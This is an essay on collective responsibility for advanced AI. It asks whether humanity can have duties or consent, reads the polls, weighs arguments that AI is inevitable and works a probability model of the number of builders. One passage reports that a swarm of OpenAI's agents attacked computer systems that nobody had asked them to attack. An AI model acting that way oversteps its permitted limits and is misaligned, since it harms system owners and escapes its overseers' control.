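Humanity may be able to do things even if it can't decide to do them. The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that even a group that isn't an agent can produce an outcome if each member can do a part in some pattern of behaviour that would reliably bring it about. A pianist and a flautist who have never met have the ability to play a duet, but fifty philosophers at a conference don't have the ability to all hit the bull's eye at darts, because it would be a fluke if they did.

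A person's part in the pattern can be very small. In one of Collins's examples, two journalists each know a scandalous fact, and the two facts together would bring down the government. A third journalist knows neither. The three can still bring down the government, because the third can play her part by staying out of the way. Collins accepts that humanity can bring it down too, although there may be little point in saying so.

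Humanity is probably able to build advanced AI in the same weak sense. A few thousand people would do the work, some millions would supply and pay them, and nearly everyone else would only have to not interfere. By the same reasoning, humanity is also able not to build it. Collins values this feature of her account because it stops people from claiming they can't do something when they are only unwilling.

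### Whether an unorganised group can have duties

Since 1970, when Virginia Held published *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*, philosophers have argued about whether humanity's ability to prevent a disaster implies that it ought to. Held imagined strangers in a subway car who watch one person beat another. Two or more of them could almost certainly subdue the attacker without serious injury to themselves, but nobody does.

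Held starts from the premise that people are responsible only for conduct whose nature they are aware of. The strangers in the subway car can all see what is happening and what would stop it, so she holds the collection responsible for failing to act as a group. She thinks that in some other cases the members are responsible for not organising themselves, though none of them is responsible for not doing what an organised group should have done.

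She also thought that every member of the collection bears this responsibility, in differing degrees. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, describes a passenger who calls the police and asks the others for help, but gets no answer. This passenger was part of the collection that failed, but it is hard to see what she did wrong. Schmid would blame the passengers who refused her.

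Stanley Bates made an objection in 1971 that is a bigger problem for extending Held's view to humanity. Petersson reports that Bates noticed the groups in Held's examples already discuss what they might do together and have at least an informal way of deciding. Eight billion people can't discuss and decide things together the way a few strangers in one subway car can.

Collins denies that unorganised groups of any great size have duties at all. Her argument has two premises.

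1. A group that isn't an agent cannot make decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can have an obligation.

In support of the first, she supposes that every person on Earth decides to halt climate change. That would be some eight billion decisions, each controlled by the person who made it, but no additional decision by humanity. A majority wouldn't make it humanity's decision either, unless humanity already had a rule that majorities decide. In support of the second, she argues that obligations exist to guide conduct and do so through decisions. People make demands of adults, companies and states, but not of infants or volcanoes.

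This doesn't excuse individuals from responsibility. In her book *Group Duties*, Collins argues that what looks like a duty of an unorganised group is really a collection of its members' duties. These can include a duty to form a group that can do what is needed, which is the subject of her earlier article *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties*. If nobody can yet make AI safe, people may have a duty to set up a body that could.

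Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, finds a difficulty with duties of this sort. The founders of a new body cannot guarantee what it will do, because a group agent may reach conclusions that its members reject. Campaigners might establish an international agency to halt dangerous training runs and then see it vote to license them. So individuals can at most have a duty to set up a body intended to solve the problem, and solving it is then the body's own duty. This seems right, and it limits Collins's proposal without refuting it.

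Bill Wringe defends the opposite view, that humanity as a whole can have obligations. He wanted to identify who owes the duties that go with a right to subsistence. If everyone has a right to enough food, somebody must have a duty to provide it, and when no state or charity does, the duty could fall on everyone together.

In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Wringe accepts that a claim about an obligation must be addressed to someone whose decisions it could affect, but he denies that this has to be whoever has the obligation. For example, the claim that very young children ought not to make a lot of noise at a play is really addressed to their parents, who must keep them reasonably quiet. Similarly, humanity might have an obligation that its members have to respond to. Wringe suggests that the German people in 1945 had a duty to hold Nazi officials legally liable, even though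 they had no state that could do it. Individuals could respond to that duty by helping to build a legal system that would put the officials on trial, which none of them could do alone.

Wringe also answers the objection that humanity can't have a duty it is unable to carry out. Someone with no money in her pocket still has to repay a loan if she can go to the bank. Similarly, humanity isn't an agent now, but nothing rules out its becoming one.

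Schwenkenbecher objects that nobody can have a duty that someone else do something, since parents, for example, can't guarantee that their children will be silent. But Wringe asks only that parents try to keep the noise down and do something about it if they fail, which they can manage. Her stronger criticism is that he treats humanity's duty to solve the problem and each person's duty to help as one duty. Once the two are separated, it isn't clear what humanity's duty adds.

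Wringe (2025), in *What Can We Do?*, gives a further reason to think that an unorganised group can have obligations. People can reasonably feel collective regret about a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, if they could have formed an agent that would have prevented it. He takes this as evidence that the group had an obligation. The feeling is familiar, but each person might only be regretting that she hadn't done more to organise the others.

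In practice these philosophers disagree less than they seem to. They all hold that individuals and organised groups are the ones who must act, and Wringe admits that it will often be unclear what a given person has to do. "Humanity must make AI safe" may be true on his view and false on Collins's, but on either view a reader can't work out from it what to do next.

### Smaller groups that could act together

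Schwenkenbecher thinks that people who don't form a single agent can still share a duty, provided they can act together. Five strangers at a car crash can agree on a goal and divide up the work, with each relying on the others. She says humanity can't do this under present circumstances, though the concept of humanity doesn't rule it out.

The chief executives of the frontier developers look much more like the five strangers. They are few, they can talk to one another, and each knows roughly what the others are building. If they could make the technology safer by slowing down together, they may share a duty to try, even though humanity does not.

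On Schwenkenbecher's account, each person has to contribute until she has reason to believe that the goal has been reached or that too few others will do their part. This creates a loophole. Suppose the heads of two companies each sincerely say, "I'll slow down if you do." Neither company slows down, because each is waiting for the other.

The philosopher Robert Goodin proposed a solution, which Schwenkenbecher adopts. Each company should promise to slow down if the other does, and also promise to slow down if the other has made that first promise. Once both companies have made both promises, each is committed to act. Schwenkenbecher thinks anyone who offers less fails in a duty to make joint action possible. The promises still have to be believable, which may be the harder problem for companies that can't see inside each other's data centres.

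### Humanity as one agent in *The Precipice*

Some writers deliberately treat humanity as an agent. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, does so in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that could destroy humanity's long-term future. He finds it useful to imagine humanity as a single coherent agent and ask what it would do if it were wise. He also phrases this as asking what everybody would do if they were well coordinated and cared about humanity's long-term interests.

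The device lets him raise questions that no government or company has much reason to ask. It leads to a three-stage strategy in which humanity first makes itself safe from such risks, then reflects at length on what future it wants, and only then pursues that future. Ord also describes humanity as lacking virtues such as patience and prudence, as one might describe a reckless teenager.

He acknowledges that this is an idealisation, which leaves out conflicts of interest and the problem of getting billions of people to work together. On practical matters, he discusses real institutions, noting for instance that the body overseeing the ban on biological weapons has a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. So it would be unfair to say he believes humanity is an agent.

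The idealisation removes selfishness and poor coordination, but it also removes the question of how to combine people's judgments. Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe were all wise, public-spirited and in constant contact, they would still need a rule for combining theirs, and different rules would lead to different answers about whether to stop. "What would humanity do?" may therefore have no single answer, even in Ord's ideal case.

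The comparison of humanity with one person also fails over risk. A climber who takes a dangerous route enjoys the view and also bears the risk of falling. When a company trains a dangerous model, its owners may receive much of the gain while people who have never heard of the company share the danger. A single agent might be prudent to accept that gamble, but imposing it on other people is a different matter. Ord's comparison is useful for showing what is at stake, but it is a poor guide to who is entitled to take the risk.

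### Climate change as a test

Climate change is the usual example in this literature, and there is better evidence about who caused it than there is yet for any harm from AI. Collins concludes that humanity is probably able to alleviate global warming but has no obligation to do so. Collins assigns the obligations to agents, including individuals such as a diplomat at a failed summit or a holidaymaker who could fly less.

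In *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014), Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg raise a different objection to talk of "humanity". They criticize the term "Anthropocene", a proposed name for a geological epoch in which humanity has transformed the planet. In their account, a small number of British mill owners, rather than humanity, adopted the steam engine, partly because it gave them more control over workers. Malm and Hornborg calculate that the rich capitalist countries had about 19% of the world's population in 2008 but had produced about 73% of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850. They argue that blaming the species leaves nobody in particular to oppose.

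The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty defended speaking of humans as a species because the rich will have no lifeboats in a climate catastrophe. Malm and Hornborg reply that the rich have had lifeboats in every disaster so far. Even if Chakrabarty is right about who will suffer, a disaster can threaten everyone without everyone having caused it.

The Carbon Majors project traces emissions to the producers of fuel and cement. In its first published study, in 2014, Richard Heede attributed 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers, including companies and states. A 2024 update linked 57 producers to 80% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022.

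Roughly nine-tenths of the emissions came from customers burning the fuel, so these figures don't show that 90 producers caused 63% of the problem by themselves. They are better evidence of where a small number of people could have made a large difference.

"Humanity" describes who builds advanced AI less accurately than it describes who warms the climate. Most people burn some fossil fuel or buy things made with it, and the burning itself does the damage. But a developer can train a dangerous model before any customer uses it. Customers' money helps pay for the next model, but using a model doesn't create it the way driving creates carbon dioxide.

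### Who may speak for humanity

A group that can't decide for itself might still have a representative who decides for it. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a crowd becomes one person by having a single representative, and needs no unity beforehand. But he required every member of the crowd to consent, because a representative needs authorisation, meaning something that entitles them to speak for others.

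The authority to speak for others can come from an appointment, as when a client hires a lawyer, or from an office, as when an elected president signs a treaty that many voters dislike. Good intentions don't provide it. OpenAI promises in its charter that AGI will benefit "all of humanity", and Anthropic's stated purpose is similar, but a company can sincerely try to benefit people who have never authorised it to do anything. Parents act for their children without being authorised by them, but most of the people AI companies hope to benefit are adults.

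In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that the problem begins with deciding what to build. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This definition reflects a judgment about which work matters, and someone who cares for a parent without pay might choose another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that when only large corporations promote a vision of AGI, power determines whose values prevail, without legitimacy. They want the public to take part in these choices. That would be easier to arrange for a town's use of AI than for a technology that affects everyone.

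Altman seems to have recognised the problem early. In 2016 he told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a new board, elected by people across much of the world, to help govern it. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Truthdig, points out that OpenAI did no such thing and accuses him of lying, though he may have meant it at the time. Such a board would have given some part of humanity a way to decide, and without one it is harder for OpenAI to say "we" on humanity's behalf.

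### What polls can show about consent

Pollsters have asked people directly about building AI that exceeds human ability.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | About 2,000 adults in the United States | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | More than 2,000 adults in Britain | Whether to ban the development of AI that is smarter than humans | 60% were in favour |

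Both sponsors campaign for restrictions on advanced AI, and the Future of Life Institute organised the 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the questions deserve a close look. The American figure of 64% groups people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would welcome it next year if it were proven safe. The finding that only about 5% wanted fast development without regulation is more informative, because it is hard to see how different wording could turn 5% into a majority.

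Truthdig cites a newer survey about AI in general, a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Truthdig concludes from this and similar surveys that the public would probably vote to end the whole endeavour. This doesn't follow, because people can be more concerned than excited about a technology without wanting to abolish it.

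Polls can refute a claim to speak for everyone. A chief executive who says that humanity wants superintelligence has to explain why most Americans and Britons tell pollsters otherwise. But a poll result doesn't amount to humanity's consent or refusal. Britain and the United States together have about 5% of the world's population, the people in a sample speak only for themselves, and nobody has agreed to be bound by what they say. Majorities in a poll can also contradict one another, as they did for Ana, Ben and Chloe. One majority might say that superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety, another that no such proof exists, and a third might still oppose ordering the companies to stop.

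Defenders of the companies can reply that people's behaviour is better evidence than their poll answers. Many people who tell pollsters they are worried about AI also use AI products every day and elect governments that support the industry.

The point about products is the weaker of the two. Using a chatbot to draft a letter isn't agreeing to superintelligence, any more than buying petrol is agreeing to a warmer climate. Some people have little choice, because many employees use whatever software their managers choose. Truthdig cites figures from the jobs site Glassdoor showing that 53% of American employees view AI negatively. Giving up the product wouldn't stop the next model either, so continuing to use it is weak evidence that a person wants that model.

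Elections are a better reply, because they authorise people to decide. A government can legitimately permit something that most voters dislike, and voters who care enough can replace that government. Americans vote on many issues besides AI, so an election result is poor evidence of what they think about superintelligence, but it still entitles Congress to legislate on the subject. If Congress passed a law expressly allowing companies to build superintelligence, Americans could no longer say that nobody with the authority to decide had allowed it. A shopkeeper in Nairobi still could, because she cannot vote for Congress and would face many of the same risks.

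## What it means to say that advanced AI is inevitable

If advanced AI were going to arrive anyway, it would matter much less whether anyone had agreed to it. Many people who write about AI think its arrival is inevitable, and the word "will" lets them suggest this without arguing for it. "AI will surpass human intelligence" can mean any of four things.

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
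|---|---|---|
| It is physically possible | "Nothing in physics rules out a machine that thinks better than people" | Proof that no machine could do it |
| It will happen eventually | "Somebody will build one some day" | Nothing that happens by any given date |
| It will happen by a stated date | "Somebody will build one by 2035" | Reaching 2036 without one |
| It will happen whatever anyone does | "Somebody will build one by 2035 even if governments try to prevent it" | A choice people could make that would prevent it |

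Each claim can be true while the one below it is false. A road tunnel under the Atlantic is probably possible, but perhaps nobody will ever dig one. Somebody may eventually cure the common cold, but not by 2035. A commuter can be right that her bus will leave at 8.15 tomorrow, even though it would stay in the depot if the driver didn't turn up.

People who call advanced AI inevitable often don't say by when. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, suggests calling an event "n-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within n years. Somebody can then claim that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable, and others can dispute the numbers. Without a number, "inevitable" means only that something will happen eventually, which is true of almost anything, including human extinction, if only because of thermodynamics.

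Calling advanced AI inevitable without giving a date lets people use the distant future to justify what they do now. Borretti imagines someone arguing that we should build superintelligence today because humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence in a million years. The premise may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, just as the fact that a person will die some day is no reason for them to die this afternoon. The argument also needs the premise that nothing worthwhile could happen in the meantime, which few people believe about AI. If we waited, researchers might learn to control the systems, and legislatures might decide who can own them.

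A forecaster can also be confident about what will happen eventually and have little idea about the next ten years. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) compares this to a journey. It may be hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to predict that after five hours she will have arrived.

### Forecasts and the idle argument

A forecast depends on what people will probably do, but an outcome is inevitable only if it would happen whatever they did. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance of superintelligence by 2035 if governments leave the developers alone, and a 30% chance if they restrict training. She thinks there is a 10% chance that they will restrict it. Her forecast is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 89%.

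It is fair to summarize these invented figures as "Superintelligence will very probably arrive by 2035", but not as "Nothing can stop superintelligence", because she estimates that a restriction would cut the chance by two-thirds. If legislators hear the 89% and decide that restriction is pointless, the forecast will have helped cause the outcome it predicted.

The legislators would be making a mistake that ancient philosophers called the idle argument. Cicero records it in *On Fate*, from 44 BC. According to the argument, fate has already settled whether you will recover from an illness, so the outcome will be the same whether or not you call a doctor, and there is no point in calling one.

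The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied that fate can settle several events together. If you will recover because you call a doctor, then it is false that you will recover whether or not you call one. In another of his examples, the fact that the wrestler Milo will wrestle at Olympia doesn't mean that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent.

This reply also applies to AI, and using it doesn't require a belief in fate. Even if it were settled that a company will train a superintelligent model in 2031, the investors' payments, the chip deliveries and the executives' orders would be settled too, so an executive couldn't cite the finished model as proof that her order made no difference.

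Chrysippus's reply does not apply to patients who would recover without treatment, for whom calling a doctor really is pointless. Similarly, a company that gave up might change nothing if several others were about to train an equivalent model. Whether a choice matters depends on what would happen otherwise, and the answer can differ between one actor and all of them. The voters in a landslide produce it together, though none of them could reverse it alone. "AI will be built whatever anyone does" may therefore be true if "anyone" means any one company, but false if it means all of them together.

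Oddly, belief in inevitability seems to make people in AI busier. Borretti thinks it convinces executives that they need to build superintelligence first, and national security officials that they need to beat China. He thinks it also leads AI safety researchers to look for ways to make superintelligence go well and hardly consider preventing it. He offers no survey, but this fairly describes much of what these groups publish.

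### The case for inevitability

The serious case for inevitability doesn't rely on fate. It has roughly four premises.

1. Advanced AI is physically possible.
2. If research continues, somebody will work out how to build it, and it doesn't matter who.
3. AI offers so much wealth or military power that those who can build it will want to.
4. Nobody can stop all of them.

Even Borretti, who thinks people can avoid superintelligence, finds the first premise reasonable. Evolution produced the brain without being able to plan ahead or easily undo earlier steps. Engineers can do both, so they may well be able to build something that does the same work faster and more cheaply. This doesn't prove the premise, but other parts of the case for inevitability are easier to challenge.

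### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the second premise a careful form, which he called the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

On this view, funding one line of research instead of another affects when people obtain a capability but not, in the long run, whether they do. Bostrom's reason is that progress elsewhere improves instruments and general understanding until "even a tiny effort" is enough to develop a neglected technology.

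Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues.

The second possibility is the important one for AI. Suppose governments banned advanced AI, the ban lasted for ever, and the rest of science carried on. Development in general wouldn't have ceased, so the conjecture's condition would still hold, and the ban would be a counterexample. This means nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a ban would fail, because anyone who accepts it has already assumed that no such ban will last.

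Bostrom's reason for the conjecture is more useful for thinking about bans than the conjecture itself. If better chips and algorithms keep making advanced AI easier to build, a ban that is strict enough today may be too weak in twenty years unless governments keep tightening it.

Bostrom gives little support to the claim that AI is inevitable in the ordinary sense. His conjecture has no date, and he points out that people who obtain a capability may not use it. He also says his general view of technology is compatible with denying "any strong version of inevitability" about the growth that actually happened. If history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or there might be only a slow trickle of inventions.

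### Simultaneous invention

Bostrom argued for his conjecture mainly from plausibility. Other writers offer historical evidence that inventions don't depend on particular inventors. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know this in advance.

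Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply this reasoning to AI. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They point out that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876, and that Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. They also note that the Aztecs and the Spaniards who reached them in 1519 both had irrigated farms, street grids, money and professional armies, after more than 10,000 years of separate development.

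They infer that nature largely fixes the order in which people discover technologies. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay it.

Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of independent discoveries like Ogburn and Thomas's show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because they don't come from a full survey of ideas. Such lists also leave out the inventions that people could have made but never did, which would count against inevitability.

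Kevin Kelly, who is sympathetic to the idea of inevitable inventions, admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that it is hard to prove. He reports that historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but he says a convincing proof would require running history more than once and getting the same result each time.

The Aztecs are perhaps as close as anyone can get to a second run of history, and the two runs differed in when inventions appeared and how people used them. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years later than in Mesopotamia. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but as far as archaeologists know, nobody there built carts, probably because there were no animals to pull them. So people had the wheel without putting it to its most important use, which Bostrom's account allows. Since the timing of a development can vary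 by two thousand years, the order in which technologies appeared can't be used to predict what will happen by 2035.

If simultaneous invention is as common as Barnett and colleagues think, no single inventor is indispensable. Gray would have had the telephone if Bell had given up. But that doesn't show that people who wanted to stop both of them would have failed.

The comparison with AI is also loose, because Bell and Gray could work in small laboratories, while a frontier developer has to raise billions of dollars and buy chips from a few suppliers. Borretti adds that AI developers' discoveries, unlike Hall's and Héroult's, aren't independent. The leading companies took up the same methods in the same order, from scaling up pretraining to reinforcement learning, while the same few experts kept moving between them.

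Barnett and colleagues also say that people who hope for AI that assists workers face a "false choice", because AI that replaces workers will be more competitive. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied in a guest post for the Cosmos Institute that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which run on electric motors rather than gas because the electricity industry influenced what consumers bought decades ago. Even if cheap refrigeration was bound to arrive, it could have run on gas. Barnett and colleagues could answer that gas and electric refrigerators do the same job about equally well, whereas an AI that needs no human help does far more work. They may be right about many jobs, but their argument depends on costs, which governments can change through taxes and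 liability law.

### Economic and military competition

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars often use the term as a criticism, because machines don't make decisions. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version in which people do. He proposed that economic and military competition explains why technology seems to develop and shape society in this way. States and companies that reject a powerful technology lose ground to those that adopt it, until they adopt it too or lose their influence.

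Each ruler or manager in this account is free to refuse, yet the overall direction is predictable. Dafoe thought that what a historian sees depends on scale. A historian who looks at several centuries will see technology driving events, while one who looks at a single laboratory will see people making choices, and both can be right.

Barnett and colleagues expect this kind of competition over AI, and they expect any nation that declines to adopt the technology to fall far behind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

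If this is even roughly right, governments have a strong motive to build advanced AI. But competition takes time to work. Barnett and colleagues use this point to discount the case of human cloning, which they accept looks like a technology the world has refused. Cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, they argue, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. They limit their conclusion to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages, and they allow that "delaying or regulating" the use of even these may be possible.

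This is a large concession, because if delay is possible, AI may be inevitable eventually but not by any date that matters to people alive now. The essay ends with a job advertisement inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". That invitation makes sense only if the date can still change, and if engineers can bring it forward, other people can presumably push it back.

Competition also gives people a reason to build advanced AI only if the builder benefits. Borretti argues that nobody would benefit from building superintelligence, because people would lose control of it. He compares humanity to an ant colony at Verdun destroyed by a stray shell. He says that if the United States and China both understood this, neither would have a reason to race, and they could cooperate out of self-interest.

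Well-informed people disagree about whether whoever builds advanced AI would lose control of it. Amodei has worked on the risks since 2016 and still thinks companies can build AI safely. A government that shares his view will see a race worth winning. The pressure to compete therefore depends partly on how dangerous governments believe AI is, and those beliefs can change.

Borretti also argues that economic value doesn't make a technology inevitable, because rich countries have given up valuable technologies out of caution. His example is nuclear power, which he calls "effectively illegal everywhere." That overstates what has happened to nuclear power, and countries restrict technologies for many reasons besides caution. He has a better answer to people who think history has a direction and superintelligence is the next step. The trends they cite would support other futures equally well,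 such as people enhancing their own minds or copying them into computers. Since these futures exclude one another, the trends can't make all of them inevitable.

### Amodei's argument that slowing down is untenable

The fourth premise is that nobody can stop all the builders. Amodei, an influential defender of this premise, wrote in his January 2026 essay that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable".

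- The formula for powerful AI is very simple, so that AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power.
- If one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
- If every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on.
- Nobody could persuade those countries to stop, because AI is so valuable and there is no meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

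He also writes that AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, or perhaps from the discovery of fire. This means only that AI would come eventually, so an engineer who accepted it in 1947, when the transistor was new, would have had no idea whether to expect powerful AI in 1960 or 2060.

The rest of the argument is better constructed than most, because Amodei considers one company, then all the companies in democratic countries, and then everyone else. His second step is plausible while several companies are close together. The last step is the weakest because it conflicts with his own proposal that democracies slow autocracies down "for a few years" by refusing to sell them chips and chipmaking equipment. If this would work, authoritarian countries would not simply carry on, and democracies have a means of enforcement, at least while they control the supply.

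Amodei calls the result a "slight moderation" because the democracies would keep building and could use the extra time to build more carefully. But in the same essay he says powerful AI could be only one or two years away, which makes a few years a long time by comparison.

Two months before the essay, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had drafted an international agreement with an enforcement plan. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is key because the parties wouldn't trust one another. The draft shows that people can work on the problem of enforcement, though it isn't evidence that governments would sign.

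Mowshowitz's more modest criticism, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, is that Amodei doesn't even discuss building the capacity to slow down later if needed. That capacity might be worth having even if Amodei is right that nobody would use it today. It is also strange that Amodei is so sure people can't coordinate when he dismisses the belief that doom is inevitable as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

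Amodei's position shifted during the year. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company meant it, saying that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

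In September, Amodei himself called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Leaders of some other large AI companies soon joined the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

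The reasons Amodei gave in January apply to a slowdown of a year or two as much as to a longer one. This weakens a defense he could offer, that he has been consistent because his plan doesn't halt training and he expects progress to "still seem fast". In September the formula was no more complicated and AI was no less valuable, but by his own account he had come to think it was more dangerous to go on at the same speed. This suggests that by "untenable" he had partly meant that slowing down wasn't yet worth the trouble.

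In November, Amodei still described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Only the claim of infeasibility bears on whether advanced AI is inevitable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, so he regards at least his own company's part as a choice.

None of this makes a slowdown likely. Anthropic says a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to take part, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes this as an extremely complex form of arms control. Still, a forecaster who thinks those developers will probably fail to agree is predicting their choices.

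### How the number of builders changes the odds

Borretti's main reply to the fourth premise is that there are very few builders to stop. He counts in effect two frontier companies, both in the same city, which have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance slightly. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. He says the spread of nuclear weapons would once have seemed more inevitable, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them.

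Having few builders makes it easier to write a rule that covers all of them, but that doesn't mean anyone will adopt it. Borretti thinks the companies have little political power to resist regulation, but Amodei complained in January that even the simplest measures were struggling to pass because there was so much money in AI.

A simple model shows why the number matters. Suppose N companies or states are trying to build a certain system, and each has the same chance, p, of succeeding in any given year. Each then has a chance of 1 − p of failing that year. If all these chances are independent, the chance that every actor fails in every one of T years is (1 − p)^(NT). The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore:

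1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

For a period of five years, this gives the following results.

| Number of actors | Each has a 10% chance per year | Each has a 2% chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 10% |
| 2 | 65% | 18% |
| 3 | 79% | 26% |
| 10 | over 99% | 64% |

The right-hand column could represent a common rule, such as a licence for large training runs, that cuts each actor's yearly chance of building the system from 10% to 2%. With two actors, the rule changes the system's arrival within five years from likely to unlikely. With ten, the system is still more likely than not to arrive in that time, but no longer almost certain to.

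The model also separates what one actor can do from what all of them can do. If one of two actors gives up, the chance falls from 65% to 41%, but if one of ten gives up, it falls only from 99.5% to 99.1%. Each of the ten could truthfully say that its own refusal would make almost no difference, even though a rule binding all ten would lower the chance by more than a third.

The claim that someone will "eventually" build advanced AI becomes easy to defend over longer periods. Two actors under the common rule have an 18% chance of building the system in five years but an 87% chance in fifty. Given unlimited time, any fixed yearly chance, however small, makes success nearly certain. This no longer holds if the yearly chance keeps falling quickly enough. If two actors each start at 10% and the figure halves every year, the chance that either of them ever succeeds is only about 34%. Bostrom's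 point about neglected technologies suggests that the yearly chance would tend to rise instead, unless governments kept tightening the rule.

Independence means that one actor's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail. Real developers are not independent, because they share methods, staff and suppliers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods can't produce the system at all, and that otherwise each actor has a 20% chance of success per year. Each actor's average chance is still 10% per year, but the chance that at least one of ten actors succeeds within five years drops from over 99% to about 50%, because in half the cases they all fail. A chip shortage could also delay all of them.

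Competition also breaks the assumption. A company may hurry when a rival makes progress, so p may rise with the number of rivals. If a company gives up, its engineers and customers may go to its competitors, so removing one actor may lower the overall chance by less than the model predicts.

The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured any company's yearly chance of building advanced AI, and that chance surely varies between companies and over time. Even the number of developers is in dispute. If each has a 10% chance per year, the chance that at least one succeeds within five years is 65% for Borretti's two companies and more than 98% for the eight developers that the Center for American Progress names. Two people who agree about everything else in the model could therefore disagree about whether advanced AI is nearly certain within five years, only because they counted the developers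 differently.

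## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Someone who believes others will build advanced AI regardless could choose not to take part. Several founders of AI companies decided instead that they should build it first.

Sam Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to make sure the technology belonged to the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was "Probably worth a conversation", and OpenAI launched that December. Altman's email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against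 him, and Internal Tech Emails reproduces it in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

Altman treated humanity as the builder when he asked whether anyone could stop AI, but Google as the builder when he asked who should be first. It is hard to imagine stopping humanity from doing anything, but Google is one company. Its managers can change their minds, and governments can regulate it. Altman also hoped to recruit many of "the top ~50" researchers, which suggests he thought the work depended on a few dozen people. He may have been right that nobody could stop them all, but he gave no reason for thinking so in his email and went straight on to how he could join them.

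### Four premises

Altman's email is a short example of the replaceability argument, which is that an actor may or should build something because others would build it anyway. A company making the full argument needs four premises.

1. If we don't build advanced AI, others will.
2. They will build it at about the same time as we would have.
3. The results will be worse if they build it without us.
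4. Our joining in won't make them go faster.

The claim that others will build it was reasonable for a company to make in 2015. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind a year earlier and would have carried on without OpenAI. The claim is less reliable for individual employees. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, used to emphasise that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations doesn't save 100 extra lives, since another surgeon would have performed many of them. One of its founders later gave this idea less weight, explaining in Todd (2015), *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, that employers often leave a skilled job unfilled when somebody turns it down, because there is no suitable substitute. Altman's 50 researchers were probably about as hard to replace as anyone.

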